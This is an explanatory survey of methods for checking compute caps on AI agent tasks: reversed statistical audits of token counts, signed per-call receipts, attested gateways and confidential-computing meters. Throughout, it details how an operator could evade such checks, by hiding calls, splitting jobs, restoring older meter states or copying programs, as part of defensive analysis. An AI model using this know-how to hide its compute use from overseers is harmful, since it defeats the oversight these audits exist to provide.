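Velasco and colleagues simulated providers running Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, using 4,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They audited an honest provider 150 times for each model, with up to 100 requests per audit, and M never reached 20. They then simulated dishonest providers that split one, two or three tokens in each output. Some split tokens at random, and others reported only splits that the model might plausibly have produced. The test detected the dishonest providers after fewer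 than about 70 outputs. It also worked when the auditor's copy of the model differed slightly from the provider's compressed version. The experiments included no real providers, and the models were instructed to answer briefly, so the results do not cover long agent tasks.

In its original form, this test cannot detect a low count. If an operator reports fewer tokens than expected, E is negative and M shrinks towards zero, which looks like especially good behaviour.

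### Dependence on the audited party

All three methods use evidence from the provider: the sealed reasoning, the training examples and answers, or the reported tokens. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all three and found that relying on this evidence left room for large misreporting. They note that weaknesses in three audits do not show that sound auditing is impossible. They recommend tying the count to evidence the provider does not control, such as metering inside protected hardware or a cryptographic proof of the inference.

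Hoque and colleagues studied over-reporting, but an operator that wants to hide compute use controls the same evidence. Hiding it may even be easier, since the operator can leave out genuine material rather than invent plausible material. A statistical audit is therefore most useful for catching carelessness and crude cheating, and for deciding which tasks to examine with stronger methods.

### Analysis: reversing the test to catch overspending

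Velasco and colleagues tested only for overcharging. The requirements for a reversed test can be worked out from their mathematics, although the figures used here are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The formula needs only a change of sign:

new M = old M × (1 − λE).

M now grows when a reported count is below the expected one, and the audit still raises an alarm when M reaches 20. If deviations in honest reports average zero and M cannot become negative, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, by the same argument.

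The checker would first need an expected count for the hidden reasoning tokens, which are likely to account for most of the compute. Velasco and colleagues' estimate works only for text the checker can read. An operator has little room to understate the count for such text, because anyone with the tokenizer can find the smallest number of tokens the text can be split into and show, without statistics, that a lower report is false. If the operator handed over all of the hidden text, the checker could count its tokens directly but would still not know whether the text was complete. The expected count therefore has to come from another source, such as the predictor PALACE.

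The checker would also have to choose λ differently, because the danger in the reversed test is an honest response much longer than expected, rather than much shorter. A large positive E could make 1 − λE negative. If an honest response sometimes exceeds its prediction by as much as 4,000 tokens, λ can be at most 1/4,000, or 0.00025. Capping E would not solve the problem, because it would remove evidence in the operator's favour, and M would tend to grow even for an honest operator.

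Suppose an operator uses an average of 1,300 reasoning tokens per call and reports 900. If the predictions are right on average, E averages −400 and the average factor is 1 + 0.00025 × 400 = 1.1. Ignoring random variation, M passes 20 after 32 calls. An agent task with hundreds of calls could reach that threshold, but a task with three calls would bring M only to about 1.33. The checker could combine several tasks, but would then learn only that the operator understates its counts in general, not which task broke the cap. An operator that understated its count on one short task and reported honestly on the rest could go undetected.

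Bias in the predictions would be more serious than random error. If the predictor overestimated honest responses by an average of 100 tokens, M would grow by about 2.5% per call, and an honest operator would trigger the alarm after roughly 120 calls. In the original test, the same bias makes false alarms less likely, so an auditor looking for overcharging can tolerate it. Hoque and colleagues found evidence of such bias when they applied Velasco and colleagues' estimator to four collections of reasoning text. Honest deviations were mostly negative, by amounts that varied between collections. A reversed test that treated these deviations as evidence of cheating would flag honest operators.

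The checker can protect honest operators by subtracting an allowance, b, for the largest average bias it considers plausible:

new M = old M × (1 + λ(−E − b)).

With b = 100, the average factor for the operator that hides 400 tokens per call falls from 1.1 to 1.075, and detection takes 42 calls instead of 32. An operator can also hide up to 100 tokens per call, on average, without making M tend to grow, which would add up to 100,000 tokens on a task of 1,000 calls. The checker should therefore add the allowance to the reported total before comparing it with the cap, or lower the cap to leave room for it.

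Setting the allowance requires honestly reported examples of known length from tasks similar to the audited one. If the operator supplies these examples, it can influence the expected count. The checker could generate them itself with an open-weight model, but would need supervised access to a private one. The checker should also be able to run the test on ordinary past records. Velasco and colleagues point out that their audit works on stored reports, so a provider that becomes honest when an audit begins can still be caught for earlier false reports.

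A checker may want to test for both under-reporting and over-reporting, since over-reporting can also hide other work. It could run the original and reversed tests side by side, allowing each a false-alarm probability of 2.5%. Both thresholds would rise to 40, and the operator in the first example would trigger the alarm after 39 calls instead of 32. Hoque and colleagues suggest a two-sided test could help, but warn it would need careful calibration to avoid false alarms.

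Even a well-calibrated reversed test would measure only the accuracy of the reported counts. Each update of M requires a reported count, so a call that the operator leaves out of the record doesn't affect the test. The checker therefore needs a reliable list of the calls that took place before it can test the counts.

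## Signed receipts for every model call in a task

A compute cap on a task limits the total used by all of its model calls. An agent may make dozens of calls to models from several companies, and each company sees only the calls it receives. To check the total, someone has to know which calls belong to the task, how much compute each one used and whether any are missing.

The signer signs each receipt with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Receipts can give a checker the list of calls it needs, but only if each receipt names the task and somebody other than the operator would notice a missing receipt.

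### Budgets that cover several calls

*Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, notes that OpenAI's servers enforce a hard cap on the output of each call. The customer's software cannot bypass this cap, but the cap cannot set one budget across several providers. Providers also have no common way to recognise an agent. In *InterSAGE* (2026), Zou, Guo and colleagues point out that usage records belong to an API key rather than to the agent that did the work, so an agent with three keys looks like three customers. They propose usage records that follow the work from agent to agent, but leave the detailed design and testing to later papers.

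*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a signed credential that one agent passes to another along with a spending ceiling, which no later holder can raise. A service that receives the credential does not count what the holder has already spent elsewhere, so an agent with a 50-cent credential could spend 40 cents at each of ten services and pass every check. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

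*Bounded Agents* (2026) includes a ceiling on compute cost that can only fall as work passes down a chain of agents. That rule alone would not keep the total within the ceiling, since an agent with a ceiling of 1,000,000 tokens could give two helpers 600,000 each. *Bounded Agents* therefore has infrastructure outside the agents' control track the budget. *Concordat* (2026) subtracts each allowance from the budget of the agent that grants it, so an agent with 1,000,000 tokens that gives a helper 600,000 has 400,000 left. An early version of its software accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by granting one.

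These methods all enforce a budget, but an outsider who wants to verify the total afterwards needs records from the companies that did the work.

### How TokenProv ties receipts to one task

TokenProv, the protocol that Du and colleagues propose, covers a chain of four parties. A user asks for a task. A harness, the software that drives the agent, generates the calls. A broker chooses a provider for each call and assembles the bill, and the providers run the models. An audit then follows the task from the user's permission to the final charge:

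1. **Authorisation.** The user signs a request identifier, a sealed fingerprint of the input, and a policy. The policy lists the permitted providers and models and sets limits on tokens, attempts, retries and spending. It also fixes the pricing rules and the deadline for producing evidence.
2. **Call identifiers.** Each time the harness starts a call, it signs a record containing a new call identifier and a hash of the authorisation. A retry gets its own identifier, so it counts as another attempt.
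3. **Handoffs.** The harness signs each call it passes to the broker, and the broker checks the record and signs it too. The broker and the provider then do the same. Both sides of each handoff keep a copy.
4. **Receipts.** The provider signs a receipt for each call it accepted, with the token counts, the charge and how the call ended.
5. **Settlement.** When every recorded call has finished, the harness signs a closing record. The broker and the harness sign the bill and enter it in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The ledger accepts only one original settlement for each authorisation.
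6. **Audit.** The auditor matches accepted calls to receipts one to one, recomputes the total from the receipts, and compares it with the bill and the signed limits.

The auditor can pick tasks to audit at random, and the user can also demand an audit. If a party fails to produce the required evidence by the deadline, the audit does not pass.

The two-party handoffs make the matching possible. The broker chooses which receipts go into the bill, so the auditor cannot detect an omitted receipt from the bill alone. But the provider has its own copy of the handoff, signed by the broker, and can send it directly to the auditor. Neither party can then deny its part in the call, whether sending it or accepting it.

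A policy may make failed calls free, but the auditor still requires a receipt for any call that failed after the provider accepted it, and applies the token limits to its usage. This suits a cap on computation, because a call that fails after 120,000 tokens has still used them, even if it is free.

### A ledger of four calls

Suppose a user authorises a task with limits of 1,000,000 tokens, five attempts and $4.00. The agent makes four calls to two providers. For simplicity, assume that provider A charges $3 per million tokens of any kind and provider B charges $5.

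| Call | Provider | Tokens | Charge | Accepted handoffs | Receipts in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 250,000 | $0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 150,000 | $0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 500,000 | $1.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 300,000 | $1.50 | 1 | 1 |
| All calls | | 1,200,000 | $4.50 | 4 | 4 |

The task went over both the token limit and the spending limit. The broker, however, has entered the receipt for call 2 twice and left out the one for call 3. Its bill comes to

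250,000 + 150,000 + 150,000 + 300,000 = 850,000 tokens,

and $3.75, so the task appears to have kept within its limits. Every signature in the bill is genuine, and the charges add up. There are four receipts for four calls, so even an auditor who knew how many calls the agent had made would find nothing wrong with the number.

TokenProv's auditor counts the receipts for each call identifier. The count must be one for every accepted call and zero for anything else. Call 2 has two receipts and call 3 has none, so the audit fails on both. Once the broker removes the duplicate and supplies the missing receipt, the total returns to 1,200,000 tokens and $4.50, and the auditor can see that the task broke its limits.

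A dollar total can be exactly right even when the list of calls is wrong. If the broker had duplicated call 1 and left out call 2, the bill would still come to $4.50 because those calls cost the same, but the token total would be 100,000 too high. A checker therefore has to match the individual calls as well as the totals, in whatever unit the cap uses.

Matching a receipt to its handoff doesn't check that the token count is accurate. If call 3 used 700,000 tokens but provider A signed for 500,000, the receipt would still match and the audit would accept the lower figure. TokenProv offers two ways to support the count. The provider can run its metering in attested hardware, where a chip signs a statement about the program that ran, or it can supply a cryptographic proof of the computation. The published tests cover only parts of these two methods.

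### What the tests measured

Du and colleagues built a prototype and ran it with five open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. All the parties ran on one server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. Each request consisted of eight calls in a row, with 2,048 input tokens and at most 256 output tokens per call, which is short for an agent task.

| Measurement | Evidence from the provider | Result |
|---|---|---|
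| Throughput compared with an unprotected service | Signed receipts | 94.4% to 107.4% |
| Added processing while a request is running | Signed receipts | 54 to 66 ms per request |
| Time before the audit, eight-call replay | Scoped proofs | 1.20 s if made at once, 8.65 ms if deferred |
| Total time for the same replay | Scoped proofs | 1.32 s if made at once, 1.34 s if deferred |
| Extra time to sign with a key in protected hardware | Isolated signing key | 0.229 ms per receipt |

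The throughput figures are for a service in which the provider signs its own counts. Signing records cannot make a model faster, so the figures above 100% reflect variation on the shared machines. That variation was large enough that, with one model, TokenProv's delay over the unprotected service averaged 8.78% but reached 42.71% in one of three rounds. The added processing time is a steadier measure. For the smallest model, it was 66 ms during the request and another 86 ms for storing evidence, settling and auditing. Together, these are less than 1% of the average request time of 18.78 seconds.

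This overhead grows with the number of calls but should not grow much with their length, because most of the work is creating and checking a fixed set of records for each call. In a separate test with 512 calls and eight recorded events per call, building the records took 0.76 seconds and auditing them took 0.86 seconds.

To defer the proofs, the provider seals the data behind each call in its receipt and makes a proof only if an auditor asks for it. Because the data is sealed before the provider learns whether it will be audited, the provider cannot substitute better data later. Deferral alone hardly reduces the work, but auditing fewer tasks does. Proving and checking a full batch of 100 requests took about 63 seconds on two processors, while auditing one request in ten took about 6 seconds. However, a checker who samples one task in ten at random has a 90% chance of missing any particular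 breach.

The proofs are "scoped" because they cover only part of what the full protocol requires. They show that the accounting figures match the ones sealed earlier, that the charge follows from the token counts, and that the request is the same one. They don't show that the model ran or that it generated the stated number of tokens. A provider that generated 700,000 tokens but sealed a count of 500,000 could still produce a valid proof. The hardware test was even narrower, since it timed signatures made with a protected key while the token accounting ran outside the protection.

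In the attack test, simulated attackers could sign false records with the harness's and broker's real keys, and in some attacks with the provider's too. They altered totals, duplicated or dropped receipts, left out accepted calls, attached one call's evidence to another, and switched to unauthorised models. After each failed attempt, they learned which check had detected it. They had 16 attempts in each of 100 episodes, and TokenProv rejected all 1,600.

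A simpler system that checked only individual signatures accepted the first attack in every episode. Another comparison system, which also checked the handoffs, the links between records and the one-to-one matching, rejected all 1,600 as well. The protection against these attacks therefore came from reconciling the records, and a checker could get most of it without proofs or special hardware. The researchers made sure the auditor had independent records of the handoffs to compare with the bill, so the test doesn't show what happens when those are missing.

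### Calls that no honest party reports

Du and colleagues' guarantee covers only the records that the auditor receives. In the four-call example, suppose the harness never records call 3 and nobody submits its handoff. The auditor then sees three calls and three matching receipts, totaling 700,000 tokens and $3.00, so the audit passes.

They tested this limit with three kinds of collusion, 500 times each. When the broker and provider attached one call's evidence to another, the auditor rejected every attempt because the harness had kept a handoff that contradicted them. The auditor accepted every attempt when the harness and broker hid a call, and when the harness, broker and provider agreed on a consistent set of records.

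Whether signed receipts work depends on whether at least one party with a copy of the evidence wants the true total known. In a billing dispute, that party is usually the user, and TokenProv assumes that the user is honest. A checker enforcing a cap cannot assume this, because the user may be the operator or may share its interest in a low total. An outside provider still helps, because it wants to bill for every call. But an AI company that runs its own agent on its own models holds the signing keys for the harness, the broker and the provider, so three signatures from it give no more assurance than one.

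Even an honest outside provider may be unable to help, because the operator could make the extra call through an ordinary account, without any of TokenProv's identifiers. The provider would record the call and bill for it, but nothing in the record would connect it to the task.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a general proof that better record-keeping by the audited party cannot solve this. Two histories can leave identical records even though the records list every action in the first history and omit one in the second, where the missing action broke the rules and no independent party recorded it. An auditor who has only the records must give the same verdict in both cases and so cannot soundly certify compliance in either.

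Signing the entries does not help, and neither does chaining them by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. In an experiment Zhao cites, researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

Zhao also shows that disproving a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. If a task is capped at 1,000,000 tokens, accurate receipts totaling 1,200,000 prove a breach, even if other receipts are missing. Receipts totaling 700,000 prove only that the task used at least that much. To conclude that the task stayed under the cap, the checker also needs a record from someone else that would have shown any further calls.

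Receipts can also go missing after they are created. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign the receipt, warns that someone who queries a log for all of a task's receipts cannot tell whether any were left out. One remedy is to send each receipt to several independent logs and query them all, so that a receipt stays hidden only if every log withholds it. This does not help with calls that never produced a receipt.

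### Gateways as a second record-keeper

A gateway is a service that gives customers access to models from many companies through one account. If an operator had to send every call through a gateway it did not control, the gateway's log could be the independent record needed under Zhao's argument, though the checker would then have to trust the gateway.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a tool called GateScope to test ten commercial gateways as an ordinary customer would. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight of the ten charged exactly what their published prices implied. The other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more.

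These comparisons used the gateways' own token counts, so they checked only the prices. One gateway's bill matched its prices perfectly, but it reported 365,097 output tokens for the test questions, compared with 201,060 when the researchers called OpenAI directly. The gateway may have inflated the count or used a different model that writes longer answers.

Lin and colleagues found signs that one gateway was substituting another model for GPT-5. Their classifier attributed 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service to GPT-5, but only 13% of the answers from the gateway, which claimed to offer the same model. An undisclosed switch matters for a cap set in operations because it changes how much computation each token represents. GateScope can warn a checker that a gateway is unreliable, but it doesn't produce signed evidence about any particular call or a total for a task.

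Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, try to make the gateway itself checkable. Du and colleagues call their system the Attested Gateway Runtime. The part of the gateway that handles requests runs in attested, hardware-protected memory. The customer supplies a contract that lists the allowed providers and models, the failures that permit a switch between them, and the maximum number of attempts. For example, the contract may require the gateway to try provider A first and switch to provider B only after a timeout.

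When the answer is complete, the program signs a record that lists every attempt, the provider's reported usage, the charge at the agreed prices, and a fingerprint of the response. In one test, Wang and Tian deleted a failed first attempt from the record, and the customer's software rejected it because it no longer contained a reason for switching to the second provider. The added delay was below half a millisecond for 95% of test requests under light load. A prototype on Amazon's cloud completed 30 live requests, each with a single permitted provider.

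These records are useful for showing where a call went. For measuring a task's computation, they leave some gaps:

- The usage figure comes from the provider, and the gateway program does not check it.
- The record gives usage only for the successful attempt. If a provider generated hidden reasoning for a minute and then timed out, those tokens would not appear.
- A response that breaks off partway produces no signed record at all.
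- The limit on attempts covers one request, not the whole task.

The company running the gateway can also withhold a record, and Wang and Tian state that their protocol does not guarantee a complete log. *AEX* (2026) signs the link between a request and its output as they pass through several companies, but it too covers only one transaction.

TokenProv and an attested gateway could cover some of each other's weaknesses. The gateway would keep a list of the calls it forwarded, and the auditor would match that list against the providers' receipts, including those for failed calls. This would miss calls that bypass the gateway, which an operator could make with its own chips or an account elsewhere. Ruling out such calls would require compute accounting.

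### Splitting a job into several tasks

An operator can also exceed a cap by splitting one job into separate tasks, without hiding any calls. In the four-call example, it could file calls 1 and 2 under one authorisation and calls 3 and 4 under another. The first task would use 400,000 tokens and cost $1.50, and the second would use 800,000 tokens and cost $3.00. Each would pass its audit with genuine and complete receipts, although the whole job used 1,200,000 tokens.

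TokenProv's ledger prevents anyone from settling the same authorisation twice, but two authorisations count as two tasks even if they belong to the same job. The receipts do not record what the work was for, so a verifier cannot use them to tell whether two tasks were part of one job.

The checker could make splitting harder by requiring its own signature on every authorisation. The operator would then need the checker's approval to open a task, and the checker would know how many tasks there were. TokenProv also seals the input and final answer of each task. A checker with permission to open both could look for one task's answer in the next task's input. This would catch an operator that copied the answer unchanged, but might miss one that reworded it. The checker would also need a rule for legitimate reuse, since a new task may properly draw on a report written last month.

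Another approach is to draw every authorisation from a shared budget, using *Concordat*'s method of subtraction. If the checker gave the operator 1,000,000 tokens for the day, the first task would use 400,000 and leave 600,000, so the second could not spend its 800,000. The operator would gain nothing by splitting work, because the limit would apply to all of its recorded work.

A shared budget is harder to set for an operator with many genuine jobs. With 100 jobs a day and a cap of 1,000,000 tokens on each, the daily budget would have to be 100,000,000 tokens. If the operator had only 95 jobs, it could claim to have 100 and spread one large job over six authorisations, the job's own and the five spare ones. The checker would therefore need its own estimate of how many separate jobs the operator had.

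## Attestation by confidential-computing hardware

A signed receipt is only as trustworthy as the party that holds the signing key, and that party is often the operator. Confidential computing can keep the key from the operator. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter it, and the chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement identifying the software the machine started. If that software counts tokens and keeps its own signing key in the encrypted memory, the operator cannot sign a false count.

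Intel and AMD processors usually protect a whole virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer with its own operating system that shares a physical server with others. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell. The A100 in the earlier example is too old to have it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that a protected GPU works only with a processor that has its own protection, so a checker has to verify both devices.

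### The chain of trust

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its GPUs prove what they are running. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process on an H100 by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. An attestation has five steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a secret key into the chip. Each chip has a different key, and NVIDIA signs a certificate that vouches for it.
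2. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory runs first. Each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage before starting it. The chip also computes a hash of what it loads, called a measurement.
3. The GPU mixes its fused secret with the firmware measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The checker sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip includes this number in its report and signs the report with the attestation key. An operator who saved a good report last month cannot reuse it, because it contains the wrong number.
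5. The checker follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy. It asks NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked, and then compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The processor follows a similar procedure, with Intel or AMD as the root of trust. It measures the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, initial files and application software before the operating system starts, according to *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for running protected workloads on clusters of machines. The whole arrangement depends on trust in the processor. Software inside the protected virtual machine collects the GPU's evidence, and the checker receives it together with the processor's report.

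Ordinary software can run these checks automatically. The journal application described in *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine started, and the GPU's evidence before sending work to a rented machine. It also refuses processors whose firmware is too old, and it sends nothing if any check fails. The reference values are part of the open-source application, so the company cannot change what the application accepts without publishing a new release.

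### What the reports leave out

An H100 report contains 64 measurement records. Each record gives the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, along with its size and the type of measurement. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the checker uses to determine which reference values to fetch. The report does not record which model the GPU ran, how many tokens it processed or how many operations it performed.

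The processor's report can identify the serving program (the software that loads the model and answers requests), but only as it was at launch. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. If a server passes attestation and then works on a task, its measurements will be the same whether the task took 900,000 tokens or 1,300,000. A second report after the task would contain a new random number and a new signature, but the same hashes.

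The software can also change after launch. *GuaranTEE (2022)*, which proposes a way to monitor protected programs as they run, points out that standard attestation cannot detect an attacker exploiting a flaw in a running program. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that in November 2026 an attacker exploited software flaws to run malicious code inside the protected environment of NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models. An operator who wanted to disable a token counter could look for similar flaws or deliberately leave one in the code.

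A launch measurement can also be incomplete. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers this perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. The security company Trail of Bits emphasised the problem in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, because settings and start-up options can change what a program does without changing the program. If a serving program reads its token cap from a setting that the processor does not measure, the operator could raise the cap from 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 and still produce a valid report. One remedy, used by the private AI service Tinfoil, is a small measured program that runs first and enforces a measured configuration file.

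### A meter inside the protected program

Researchers have put meters inside protected programs before. *S-FaaS (2018)* measures the resources used by small cloud programs from within an Intel enclave, a protected region that holds a single application. It describes an earlier system, VeriCount, that measures computing time, memory and network use in the same way, and another that counts instructions by updating a running total at the start of each block of code. Time is harder to measure than instructions because the program may depend on the operating system for clock readings. *S-FaaS* notes that the operating system can delay the final reading and make a job look longer. This would overcharge a customer who pays by the second, but it would not help an operator hide work from a checker.

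For AI services, Gloria Z suggests requiring the attested serving program to record the computation used by each request and to add regular summaries to a public log that reveals any tampering. The same idea could enforce a cap on one task. Take the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters and a cap of 1,000,000 tokens. The meter could work as follows:

1. The checker reviews the serving program and records the hash of the approved version. The hash must also cover the model and the rules for counting tokens.
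2. The program starts in a protected virtual machine and creates a signing key that never leaves it. The checker sends a fresh random number, a task identifier and the cap. The attestation report ties the program's public key to the approved hash and the random number.
3. The program sets its counter to zero. It adds every prompt token that the model processes and every token that the model generates, including hidden reasoning and abandoned attempts.
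4. When the counter reaches 1,000,000, the program stops generating.
5. The program signs the task identifier, the total and the reason it stopped.

Suppose the operator has used 900,000 tokens and submits a call that needs another 400,000. The program generates the first 100,000 and stops, bringing the total to 1,000,000. The operator cannot get the remaining 300,000 tokens from this program or make it sign for only 900,000. The checker also knows which model ran, so it can convert that total into operations, here about 1.6 × 10^16.

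The conversion depends on accurate evidence about the model. Gloria Z warns that a badly designed hashing scheme could give two quite different models the same hash, for example if it doesn't specify the order of the values. The program's count also can't be checked against an independent hardware count, because NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in confidential-computing mode.

### Rollback, copies and interruptions

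The operator still controls the power switch and the disks. Suppose the program saves its state when the token counter is at 500,000 and again at 900,000. If the operator then restarts the machine and restores the older state, the program will allow another 500,000 tokens. The task could use 1,400,000 tokens, but the final signed total would be 1,000,000.

The checker needs to know which saved state is the latest. The program could not establish this by encrypting and signing its state, because an older state is also genuine. Du and colleagues describe an attested mode for TokenProv in which each signed record contains hashes of the states before and after a step, and a separate mechanism confirms that the starting state is correct. The checker could provide that mechanism by keeping the latest hash on its own server. After a restart, the program would request this hash and continue only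 from the matching state.

The same record would prevent an operator from exceeding the token limit by copying the program. Without it, two copies started from the 500,000-token mark could each use the remaining 500,000 tokens. A checker that accepts only one successor to each state would accept the first copy's update and reject the second's.

The program could reserve tokens in blocks, because contacting the checker after every token would be far too slow. Before generating the next 10,000 tokens, it would report that it had already used them. If the machine crashed partway through the block, the recorded count could be up to 10,000 tokens too high, or 1% of the cap, but never too low. An operator would therefore gain nothing by deliberately shutting the machine down, and an honest operator whose machine crashed would lose only a small part of its allowance.

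An operator could also shut the machine down before the program signs a total. Confidential computing does not prevent this, since Nertney and Mandakolathur list denial-of-service attacks as out of scope. The checker therefore needs a rule for unfinished tasks. It could treat the last reserved block as the total, as long as the checker accepts no further work on the task.

### Counting text that someone else generated

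A simpler design would leave the model on ordinary machines and put only the token counter in protected hardware. The operator would give the finished text to the counter, which would count the tokens and sign the result. Hoque and colleagues consider this design as a defence against overcharging. It would work when the customer can read all of the text and the dispute is only about how to divide it into tokens, because the provider could no longer inflate the count by dividing the text differently.

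Hoque and colleagues point out that when reasoning is hidden, a provider could submit invented or padded text and receive a valid receipt for tokens the model never generated. The weakness is just as serious when enforcing a cap. An operator could generate 1,300,000 tokens on its own machines, submit 900,000 of them, and receive a genuine signature for 900,000. The count would be correct for the tokens submitted, but the other 400,000 would never reach the counter.

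The count therefore has to come from the program that runs the model. Hoque and colleagues propose this kind of attested inference but do not build it. They list its cost at scale and its reliance on hardware vendors as open problems. An attested gateway such as the one Wang and Tian built does not solve the problem, because it receives its usage figures from the provider.

### What the protection costs

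Confidential computing slows a machine down mainly because data and commands must be encrypted on their way to the GPU and between GPUs. The arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. The most detailed measurements on recent chips are in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing software developer Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with protection on and then off, and changed nothing else.

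| Study | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | The same model | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B with adapted software, ten combinations of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B with standard software | 34% to 39% |
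| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |

The large slowdown for Qwen3-8B comes from the software. Serving programs normally copy each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In protected mode, the standard software had to wait for each copy to finish, so the GPU sat idle between steps. Adapted software keeps the copying from holding up the GPU, which removes nearly all of the delay.

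Protection also adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor submits work to the GPU. In one test, a serving program did this about 185 times per generation step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. Grouping many pieces of work into one submission avoids most of this delay. In a synthetic test, grouping reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Confidential computing may reduce performance more on agent tasks than the best figures suggest, because each agent call often has a long prompt and a short answer. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss fell from about 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers. With 32,000-token prompts and 256-token answers, the loss was 14.5% in a setup that split the model's attention layers across GPUs. A different model lost only 1.9% at the same lengths in a setup that avoided this split.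 Most of these results come from single runs, which Asad and Grunseid say can vary by about two percentage points.

*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested the older H100, using a single GPU that repeatedly swapped three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in and out of memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31% to 41%. This workload is close to a worst case because loading a model requires sending all its parameters over the encrypted connection. A server that keeps one model in memory only has to load it once.

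A checker that requires protected hardware would have to allow for these delays when setting a cap in chip-seconds. A job that takes 170 seconds without protection would take about 175 seconds with a 3% loss of throughput and about 280 seconds with a 39% loss. A cap in tokens would not need to change. None of the studies measured the overhead of a token meter, but counting tokens and signing a total should take very little computation compared with running the model.

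### Services that offer attestation

By late 2026, several large companies and a few small ones were offering or testing attested AI services, nearly always to protect privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the company's phones and computers. *OpenPcc (2026)*, which presents an open design of the same kind, calls Apple's system the state of the art. It finds Google's Private AI Compute hard to verify because Google has published neither the source code nor the finished program. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta's promise that nobody at Meta or WhatsApp can read the messages that Meta's service processes.

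Companies that sell models to businesses have followed. Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). It plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. In November, OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Anthropic has published design principles in its *Confidential Inference Paper*, though *OpenPcc* notes that the paper did not include an implementation others could deploy.

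Phala, NEAR AI and Venice promote attested access as their main feature, but they are small. Miller estimates that attested providers carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day. Their software has also received little independent review. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of a component that all three rely on. Volunteers do most of the checking. One group noticed part of the weakness behind the NEAR AI attack months before it happened, but missed the steps the attacker used.

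None of these services appears to attest how many tokens a task used. Phala's resale of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes closest. The catalogue page for that model, Phala's *OpenAI* (2026), lists a receipt identifier and an attestation report for Phala's gateway, but no attested token count.

Gloria Z argues that these products could still make verification much easier, because companies already pay for the hardware, audits and public logs to win customers. A checker could ask for a meter in the same program, but the meter would have to send data out of an environment designed to reveal as little as possible. Although a total for each task reveals far less than the text does, Gloria Z warns that even the timing and volume of requests can identify users.

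A customer or checker must also confirm that the protection is switched on. According to Miller, a Phala server breached in 2026 was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. A checker who examined Phala's published code but did not request an attestation report from that server would not have known this.

### Whom the checker must still trust

Confidential computing was designed for a customer who writes a program and rents a machine from a company it does not fully trust. Under a compute cap, the operator may write the program, own the machine and control the building, and each of these roles weakens the evidence that attestation provides.

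Attestation requires trusting the chip maker, because anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, could sign a convincing report for any software without having the chip. A customer can reasonably assume that Intel or NVIDIA would not risk its business to help one client cheat. A government checking another government's compliance may not accept that assumption, and Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country is probably unacceptable. The problem is worse when Google runs AI on chips it designed, because the operator is then also the chip maker.

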